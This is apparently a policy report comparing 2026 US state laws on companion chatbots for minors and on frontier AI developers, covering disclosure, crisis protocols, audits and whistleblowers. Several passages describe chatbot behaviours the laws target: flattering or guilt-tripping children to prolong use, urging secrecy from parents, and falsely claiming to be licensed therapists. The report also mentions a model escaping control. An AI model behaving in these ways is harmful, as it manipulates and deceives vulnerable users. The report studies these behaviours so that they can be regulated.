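Georgia and Connecticut also chose hourly reminders for minors. A minor who talks to a chatbot for an hour and a half would see a reminder under an hourly rule but not under a three-hour one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that the hourly interval could become the default for adults too, if operators prefer to treat all users alike.

### Rules for minors

New York's and Rhode Island's laws give minors no more protection than they give adults, though according to Public Citizen, New York separately banned companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms in 2026. SB 243's rules for minors cover little beyond sexual material and reminders.

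Washington went much further. Its law names eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when they know a user is a minor. They include:

- prompting the child to come back for emotional support or companionship;
- "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use";
- simulating loneliness or guilt when the child tries to leave;
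- encouraging the child to keep information from parents;
- asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* contains a similar list and adds unpredictable rewards.

The word "designed" may be hard to apply in both states. A language model can learn to flatter people without any engineer deciding it should, because users rated flattering answers highly in training. An operator could then argue that nobody designed the flattery. A court might answer that a company adopts the flattery as a design if it notices it and keeps it, but neither statute settles the question.

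Oregon's law lists simulated romantic interest and emotional dependence as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. An operator could argue that the rule doesn't cover a flirtatious reply from an openly artificial character because the reply deceives nobody. Georgia's law avoids this problem by putting romantic role-play in a separate list.

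Connecticut's rule is the toughest. Tobey and colleagues explain that it bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include encouraging disordered eating or violence, engaging in romance, offering mental health services (with narrow exceptions) and fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence".

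This is very close to California's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed because he feared it would keep minors off chatbots altogether. It also has the same weakness, which is that even a careful company can rarely rule out a bad reply.

Connecticut's version is less threatening to companies because only the attorney general can enforce it, whereas AB 1064 would have let children and their parents sue for punitive damages. An attorney general can decide not to sue a company that tested its product thoroughly. The rule was also a small part of a 39-section act that covers hiring software, social media and many other subjects, which may have helped it avoid a campaign like the one industry ran against AB 1064. Governor Ned Lamont, who had threatened to veto a broader AI bill the year before, signed the act.

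Public Citizen rates Connecticut's law as protecting minors only from "extreme harms", the same rating it gives SB 243. Of the 2026 laws in the table, it credits only Washington's with protecting minors from manipulative features, and says Georgia's partly does. The rating seems unfair to Connecticut, because its law's list also covers manipulation.

### Crisis protocols

Every state in the table requires a crisis protocol. New York's law requires only reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm, followed by a referral. If a user writes about self-harm every night for a month, the operator could comply by giving the same hotline number each time.

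Under Oregon's law, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention". The statute does not specify the intervention, which the operator has to work out using "clinical best practices and expertise", and it does not require a human to read the conversation. When the operator identifies a user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead of the 988 hotline.

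Georgia requires "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators", again without defining them. Its protocol must also cover self-harm related to eating disorders and serious injury from threats of violence. Connecticut's protocol covers physical violence and uses the same clinical language as Oregon's. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Connecticut defines neither "evidence-based methods" nor "clinical best practices", so companies will have to guess which detection tools and how much expert advice will suffice.

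Oregon and Washington changed one part of California's approach by requiring operators to publish their yearly number of crisis referrals. California's SB 243 requires operators to send that number to a state office. Georgia also requires publication. Published figures are easier to find, but they will be as hard to interpret as California's.

### Posing as a professional

Washington's law has no rule against a chatbot claiming to be a therapist or doctor. Oregon's law bars "material misrepresentation" about a chatbot's identity or capabilities, but only when the user is a minor.

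Georgia forbids an operator to "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" a chatbot to claim a licence in mental health, medicine or counselling, unless the operator is authorised to provide those services. This would cover a company that advertises a licensed AI therapist. It might not cover a company whose users create their own characters. If a user creates a "therapist" that then falsely claims a licence, the company did not program the claim and may not have known about it.

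Colorado's rule covers the most professions. An operator may not state that a chatbot's output comes from, is endorsed by or is equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, according to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act. The professions include health-care providers, dietitians and attorneys. It is less clear whether a false claim made by the chatbot during a conversation counts as a statement by the operator.

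Tobey and colleagues also count at least eight state laws that deal only with chatbots used for mental health, including laws in Nevada, Utah and Illinois. One of these laws could apply to a companion app even in a state with no general companion-chatbot law.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

These duties apply only to chatbots that meet the definition. Oregon and Georgia followed New York's definition, which covers systems designed to simulate a relationship, so a chatbot that never asks unprompted emotional questions seems to fall outside their laws too.

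Washington's law instead covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", regardless of what the company intended. California's definition is similar but also requires that the system can meet a user's social needs.

The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska start with a broader definition, covering systems that simulate human conversation. Colorado's law applies to any publicly accessible AI system that "primarily" does this. Tobey and colleagues also put Connecticut in this group, but the Future of Privacy Forum, which describes the wording in more detail, says Connecticut's definition concerns systems that can sustain a relationship over time. The table follows the Forum's reading.

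Exemptions can remove most of the coverage that a broad definition provides. In an investigation published in September 2026, NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country, and that some of the laws enacted in 2026 would exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found very similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in March. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. That exemption could cover, for example, Meta's assistant in Instagram, an app millions of teenagers use. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

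NPR's claim about exemptions is fairly accurate for Georgia's statute. The makers of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could argue that they did not design these general assistants to simulate a relationship, or that the assistants do not ask unprompted emotional questions. Georgia also excludes systems "designed and marketed primarily for" software development, research, technical assistance or enterprise productivity. General assistants help with all of these, so their makers could try to use that exclusion too.

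Washington's definition of a companion chatbot covers ChatGPT and Gemini, because both give human-like responses, can remember a user and can carry on a relationship over many sessions. The state exempts bots used only for business purposes, productivity or technical assistance, unless they sustain a relationship and are likely to provoke an emotional response. Nebraska's exemption for chat features inside other apps may cover some of the most widely used assistants, but probably not the stand-alone ChatGPT app.

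Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in writing the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators. Consistent requests in several states could produce similar bills even if Google never gave legislators a full draft.

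Google's support did not guarantee that an exemption would survive. Hawaii's final law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues. The first version of Georgia's bill filed in the General Assembly regulated "conversational AI services". Legislators later replaced that term with "AI companion chatbot", but one clause of the final act still protects developers of a "conversational AI service", which the act never defines.

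CCIA (2026), the trade association that had fought AB 1064, asked Governor Brian Kemp to veto Georgia's bill because it considered the definition too broad. It argued that phrases such as "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" were subjective and could cover businesses that should be exempt. Kemp signed the bill in May. CCIA and the critics of the exemptions may both be right about the wording, since a vague definition can leave small companies unsure whether the law covers them and also help large companies argue that it doesn't.

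### Knowing who is a child

A 15-year-old might give a false birth date when she opens an account, then mention her ninth-grade homework most evenings. Whether the rules for minors protect her depends on what the state expects the operator to know.

In Washington, those rules apply if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. A company that never examined her messages could say that it didn't know. In Oregon and Connecticut, the company only needs "reason to believe" she is a minor, and the homework probably gives it one. Georgia's similar test is whether the operator "reasonably should have known".

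Georgia also requires "commercially reasonable" age checks, but only before a user reaches a feature that may generate sexually explicit content. Only Colorado requires operators to estimate the age of all their users, by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. But its special rules for minors apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. It is unclear whether an operator knows this if its software estimates a 70% chance that the user is under 18.

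Checking identity documents to verify age would make adults give up their anonymity to talk to a chatbot, often about private matters. Bagchi told Transformer that there was "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive", though that is too strong for age estimates based on data a company already holds. Georgia forbids companies to sell the data they collect for age checks or use it for anything else. They must delete it within 24 hours, or within a longer period if another law permits one.

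### Who can sue

Oregon's law relies entirely on private lawsuits and, as Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out, gives the attorney general no power to enforce it. Anyone who suffers a financial loss or another actual injury because of a violation can seek an injunction and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and the court can award legal fees. So if an operator never writes a crisis protocol, the state cannot sue under this law, and private parties can sue only after the failure injures someone.

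In Georgia, by contrast, only the attorney general can sue under the act, for up to $10,000 per knowing violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for each user affected, so an operator that knowingly withheld the required protections from 1,000 children for 30 days could owe up to $300 million. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

An actual penalty would probably be far lower. The attorney general must prove a knowing violation, and may give a first offender 30 days to correct some violations. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told Transformer that enforcement by attorneys general alone can fail because many lack staff and have to ask for money.

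Washington allows both kinds of lawsuit by treating a violation as an unfair practice under its consumer protection act. But LexBlog notes that private plaintiffs there get no fixed minimum in damages, which gives them less reason to sue over a small injury.

### Colorado's rules

Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana died after using Character.AI, asked legislators in Colorado, her home state, for a law to make chatbots safer for minors, NPR reports. The bill that passed drew more opposition than Nebraska's. The House approved the final version 42 to 22 and the Senate 24 to 11, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 29.

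When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it may not offer points or rewards to encourage use. It must take "technically feasible" measures against sexually explicit content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. Read literally, this is stricter than the "reasonable" measures most states require, because a feasible safeguard can cost more than a company thinks reasonable. The law is also one of the few that require a chatbot to stop engaging in some situations. Operators must have a protocol for this when a user they know to be a minor raises sexual conduct with a minor.

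Operators must report each year to the attorney general on their crisis protocols. On August 11, the attorney general's department released draft rules that would clarify what operators must do to protect users and what they must report (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The department scheduled a public hearing for October 26. The rules would take effect with the law on January 1, 2027, so companies would have little time to adapt to the final version.

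Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the draft rules for Colorado's chatbot law and its new act on automated decisions would create more work for companies than the two statutes suggest. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the official estimate of the chatbot law's cost, predicts only a minimal increase in the state's own workload. Such a small increase would be hard to reconcile with regular investigations of large AI companies.

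### Tennessee's two studies

Tennessee is not one of the twelve states, although two national summaries credit it with stricter laws than any of them. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, describes SB 1493 as an enacted law that makes it a felony to train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and that lets people sue for $150,000. Public Citizen also lists SB 1493 as a ban on training manipulative chatbots, and SB 1700 as a law that protects minors from extreme harms.

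Both laws only commission studies, according to the official record. Senator Becky Massey's original version of SB 1493 would have created a felony, but legislators replaced that text before passing the bill on April 23. The enacted version requires TACIR, the state's commission on intergovernmental relations, to report on AI by January 31, 2027, according to FastDemocracy (2026).

The first version of Tennessee's SB 1700 would have been harsher than Connecticut's law (Tennessee General Assembly, *Senate Bill 1700*, 2026). It would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot "capable of" any of seven harms, such as encouraging self-harm or secrecy, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. Operators would also have had to show a pop-up notice every 30 minutes and publish safety tests. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, and users and parents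 could have sued for punitive damages.

A Senate committee replaced all of this with a study of possible regulation, including its constitutional limits and its costs to business. A second amendment removed the deadline. TACIR plans to approve its final report in January 2028, a year after the first study.

The mistakes probably arose because both acts kept their original bill numbers. Someone who saw that SB 1493 had become law could easily have opened the version its sponsor first filed. Tennessee passed only one chatbot law with binding duties in 2026, and it prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself to the public as a qualified mental health professional.

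## Frontier laws in New York, Illinois and Connecticut (December 2025 to July 2026)

Within ten months of California enacting SB 53, three more states enacted rules for frontier developers. New York and Illinois adopted most of California's law, but New York left out whistleblower protection and Illinois added mandatory outside audits. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower rules, in the same act as its rules on companion chatbots.

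### How the RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

By then she and the legislature had agreed to rewrite it the following year, in what New York calls a chapter amendment. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

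The text she signed was considerably tougher than California's law. It covered only models with computing costs of at least $100 million, the same minimum as in SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Another Mondaq summary lists requirements for a yearly independent audit and for giving the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols.

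Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced the law's entire text with one modelled on SB 53. The new text replaced the cost threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and removed the audit and the state's access to unredacted protocols. It also moved the law's start date from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027. Lowering the fines and removing the audit did little to make the law more specific, so the larger aim was probably to match California.

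New York requires incident reports sooner than California does. It also has a register of large developers and an office that can write rules, both of which California lacks.

### What New York requires from January 2027

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety plan. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical plans and transparency reports. The two laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, so New York's has the same difficulty as California's with harm that builds up over many separate incidents.

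California requires a company to explain in its plan how it "approaches" the ten matters. The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a plan that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" them. The difference may matter because New York's attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document. She could argue that a plan full of vague promises breaks the law, which would be harder to argue in California.

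**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, whichever is earlier, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. The initial report needs to include only the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company can add to it later.

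New York copied California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its 24-hour rule for imminent danger, so the faster deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the public will not see the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, the state must publish a yearly summary that does not identify any company.

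**Registration.** To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement names the company's major owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it at least every two years, and can owe $1,000 a day if it fails to file. Officials cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

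Under SB 53, outsiders have had to guess which companies meet the compute and revenue thresholds. New York, by contrast, must publish a list of registered companies, although the list will omit any company that wrongly thinks it is below the thresholds.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Injured people cannot sue under the act.

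### The office that receives the reports

The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. Hochul announced his appointment in September, a little over three months before the law was to take effect. Registration opened on November 10.

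DIGIT has more power than California's Department of Technology, which can only recommend that the legislature make changes. DIGIT can make rules to carry out the act, and it can consider requiring companies to report or publish more, such as additional information after an incident. A company also needs DIGIT's agreement to send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months, while in California the company chooses its own reasonable schedule.

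Hochul suggested that the state might also look into an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down. The act's rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication but not model design. DIGIT could probably require companies to disclose whether they have such a switch, but requiring them to build one would probably take a new law.

Attorney General Letitia James, who enforces the act, announced a unit for this work on November 17. James (2026), in *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, lists data privacy, online safety, cybersecurity and digital scams among its subjects. From June 2027, the unit will also enforce additional protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The same unit will therefore enforce New York's separate laws on catastrophic risk and chatbots.

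### No whistleblower rules in New York

The final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. None of its ten sections concerns employees, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also concludes that New York has no such provisions. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published in January before the amendments passed, had reported that the act would forbid retaliation against employees.

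The RAISE Act preserves AI workers' rights under other laws, including New York's general whistleblower law. But these workers lack the extra measures that SB 53 created, such as an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's investigation.

James's office offered a partial substitute in September 2026, when it asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but it offers little protection if only a five-person safety team knew about the problem.

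### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, uses the same definitions as California's law. It also requires safety plans to cover the same ten matters, requires the same transparency reports, and has the same ban on misleading statements. Its 72-hour deadline, register and maximum fines resemble New York's, though companies must renew their registration every year and send incident reports to the attorney general as well as the state's emergency management agency. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor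 start a year later.

From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

The company must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

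The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on plans, disclosures and truthful statements. The report must describe and explain any material departure from those rules, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

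Suppose a company's plan requires two senior managers to approve a risk assessment before any release, but the company releases a model two days before the second manager approves the assessment. Under SB 53, the public would probably learn of this only if an employee reported it. In Illinois, an auditor who reads the internal records may discover the early release. It should then appear in the audit report, and the attorney general could use it as evidence that the company broke its own plan.

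Suppose both managers approved the release on time, but the plan defined a dangerous capability in a way that almost no model would meet. The company would still have followed its plan, and the auditor would not need to object. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. Illinois's failed combined bill, SB 3261, would have gone further by requiring a plan that, if followed, would prevent unreasonable risk.

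The audits have other weaknesses. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors agree far less on how to examine an AI safety test than a balance sheet. The company also redacts the audit report, and the act gives officials a right to see only the redacted version.

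Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly treats the law as a move from self-reporting to verification. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, AI safety experts said it would be the country's leading check on the power of major AI companies. An auditor who can read internal records will find broken promises that a journalist comparing published documents would miss. The auditor's knowledge of a company may also make it harder for the company to write an empty plan the next year.

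Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than New York. Staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents get much the same rights as in California. The new law also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. This amendment matters because the new law sets no fine for retaliation and gives nobody a right to sue, so a dismissed engineer would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act.

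### Why OpenAI supported the law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but two years later endorsed SB 315, which includes the kind of audit that industry had resisted in other states. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's reasons in *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, published in the Daily Herald.

She argued that the law applies to the largest developers and the most serious risks, and that with audits the state doesn't have to take a company's word that it complies. She also called it "reverse federalism", meaning that states converge on one set of rules that Congress can later adopt nationally.

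Unlike SB 1047, SB 315 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model or require the ability to shut one down, which makes this change of position easier to understand. OpenAI already had to publish a safety plan in California and would soon have to in New York, so the main new cost was the audit, which its largest competitors would also have to pay for.

OpenAI's record in Illinois gives critics reason for a less generous interpretation. Earlier in 2026 it had backed a different bill, SB 3444. According to the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A family whose relatives died because of a developer's mere carelessness could have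 lost its claim. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that Anthropic opposed the bill.

In April, when OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, its representative warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". In July O'Leary hoped for a "harmonized federal framework". OpenAI seems to have wanted a single national standard throughout, and to have accepted audits as a condition of getting one. If Congress adopted Illinois's rules and displaced state law, no state could later demand more, such as an assessment of whether a safety plan is adequate.

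But SB 315 contains no liability shield and leaves existing legal claims intact, so OpenAI endorsed a law that lacks the main benefit SB 3444 would have given it. Whether the audits will work also depends little on OpenAI's motives.

### Connecticut's whistleblower section

Section 2 of Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Lamont signed in May 2026, applies to frontier developers and took effect on October 1. It requires no published safety plan, incident report or outside audit. (Another section sets up a pilot program for outside verification of compliance with state AI and privacy laws.)

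By January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must have an anonymous reporting channel, much like the one California requires, for employees responsible for serious risks. They can use it to report a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the information stays inside the company.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the laws in the other three states, because it leaves out a model's escape from control. An employee worried that a model might escape would have to connect the escape to a harm that the definition lists, such as a cyberattack.

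Connecticut's ban on retaliation forbids a developer to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Connecticut's Online Safety Act* (2026) summarises this as a ban on the retaliation itself. Under the actual wording, a company with no written policy could dismiss an engineer for reporting a risk and argue that it had enforced no rule. A court might well reject that argument, since it would defeat the purpose of the section. California and Illinois word their bans similarly, but Illinois's amended Whistleblower Act also forbids the retaliation itself.

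The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The attorney general can also seek a court order to stop the violation, which is a more serious threat.

### Does the section help an employee who reports danger to children?

The same act regulates companion chatbots. Among other duties, an operator must take measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm by users the operator knows are under 18. We might expect the whistleblower section to protect employees who report a company for failing to do this.

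Suppose an engineer works for a frontier developer that also runs a companion chatbot. She discovers that the chatbot has been encouraging 14-year-olds to cut themselves, and that her managers know.

If she tells her manager, the rule on catastrophic risk does not protect her, because these are separate injuries to individual children, not a single incident with more than 50 victims. For the same reason, the company does not have to accept her report through the anonymous channel. A colleague who warned the same manager about biological weapons could rely on both the rule and the channel if dealing with such risks was part of his job.

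She is better off going to the attorney general. Section 2 also bars a frontier developer from having a policy of punishing any employee for activity that Connecticut's general whistleblower law protects. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that this includes reporting suspected illegal conduct to the proper authorities. The failure she discovered may well be illegal from January 1, 2027, when the chatbot rules take effect.

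But the general law would already protect that report at any company. Section 2 adds only the ban on such policies, the $1,000 penalty and the attorney general's power to seek a court order. It adds nothing for employees of companion-app companies that train no frontier model, although many of the riskiest chatbots may come from such companies. It also doesn't help an employee who reports a harmful but legal design.

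The two parts of SB 5 work together only indirectly. The chatbot rules make some dangers to children illegal, and the general whistleblower law protects people who report them to the state. SB 315 does not mention chatbots, but Illinois's general whistleblower law would do more for the engineer because it protects employees who tell a supervisor, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

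### The four laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plan and audits from 2028 | October 1, 2026 |
| Coverage | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Frontier developers; internal channel only above $500 million revenue |
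| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Special whistleblower rules | Staff who deal with critical safety incidents | None | Same staff as California; any employee who reports a violation | Similar staff, for catastrophic risk; any employee who reports suspected illegal conduct to authorities |
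| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |

Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring both regard the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a national standard in practice. That is largely true of published documents, because a company operating in all three states can write one safety plan for them, and anyone in the country will be able to read the Illinois audit summary.

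Other states do not automatically receive the confidential reports that developers send to New York, so California could wait 15 days for information that New York received in three. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies, and shared reports remain exempt from New York's public records law.

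New York and Illinois also prepared for a federal law. DIGIT can let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports instead of New York's. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act only if that standard also required independent audits. Congress could still expressly preempt the Illinois act with a weaker law.

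## California's SB 1119 and the use of safety plans for children's chatbots (October 2025 to September 2026)

In September 2026 California applied several of SB 53's tools to the harm that companion chatbots can do to children. SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires operators to assess risks to children and publish a child safety policy. Large operators must also pay for outside audits. The law also sets rules for the chatbots themselves, including rules on flattery and time limits. Many of its ideas came from a ballot initiative that grew out of Newsom's veto of AB 1064.

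### From the veto to the ballot

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed the California Kids AI Safety Act, a proposed ballot initiative that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Californians can pass an initiative without the governor if enough voters sign a petition to put it on the ballot and a majority then approves it.

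The initiative went further than the bill. It would have required independent audits and required the attorney general to sort AI products for children into four risk levels. Harmed children could have claimed $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million each, or three times their actual damages if that was more. The campaign started with $1 million and needed 546,651 signatures.

OpenAI backed a competing initiative. On January 9, 2026, it merged its proposal with that of Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the resulting Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have given parents control over their children's use of AI and banned advertising aimed at children. It would also have required companies to use age-assurance technology and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

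By settling, Common Sense Media avoided a campaign against a much richer opponent, and OpenAI avoided the risk that voters would approve the harsher text. That risk was considerable, since more than 70% of respondents in a survey cited by MultiState wanted AI companies to be liable for their chatbots' advice.

Other child-safety groups objected to both the initiative's content and the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites a March 18 open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, wrote that the initiative contained "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. An initiative's wording is fixed once a campaign starts collecting signatures, so groups that had not helped write it could only support or oppose the whole text.

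Some of the distrust dated from the previous autumn. The day after the veto, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. In a statement from her office, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused the company of choosing "'usage-maxxing' over safety". Parents would have to trust OpenAI's age checks to keep children from using the feature.

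Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put the initiative on hold. According to the committee, both supporters and opponents of SB 1119 preferred to settle the matter in the legislature.

### How the bill changed

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17 as a statement of intent and added its substantive provisions on March 25, a week after the open letter. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan introduced a parallel bill, AB 2023, and both bills built on the initiative. The three legislators eventually focused on SB 1119. AB 2023 went to the inactive file on August 30 at Padilla's request (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026).

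By the committee's July hearing, Common Sense Media, Encode and Children Now supported SB 1119, though Encode and Children Now wanted it stronger. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective would support it only if legislators borrowed from a New York bill modelled on AB 1064. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted to ban companies from programming chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

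CalChamber led a coalition that opposed the bill unless amended. It argued that yearly risk assessments and audits would be burdensome, and that companies could not work out what would cause severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" because children differ so much. TechNet said that SB 243 had just taken effect, so it was too early to tell whether it was working, and that the two laws would overlap. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies.

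Legislators made concessions to both sides over the summer. For industry, they repealed SB 243's overlapping rules for minors and replaced the yearly risk assessment with one before each significant release. For the advocates, they added rules against simulated romance and against encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. They also tightened the rule on push notifications. The June version would have stopped them only at certain hours, but the final law requires them to be off by default.

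The August 17 version contained a more ambitious rule, which would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". This general duty resembled the standard in SB 1047 and would have covered dangers that the bill's specific rules missed. The version history from CalMatters (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) together show that legislators removed the duty 11 days later, on August 28. On the same day they removed punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim.

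OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak to Newsom that week, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. OpenAI's letter urging Newsom to sign the bill, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), is also dated August 28. The amendments may have helped win OpenAI's support, but there is no public evidence that the company asked for them, and it had already backed an initiative with a similar structure.

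The company had other reasons to support the bill. Ten days earlier it had launched ChatGPT for Teens with parental controls and break reminders, so it had already paid for some of the safeguards the law would require of its competitors. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in Hutchinson's (2026) *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, says companies that spend money on safeguards generally want their competitors to face the same requirements. OpenAI also supported three other California AI bills while asking Congress for national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

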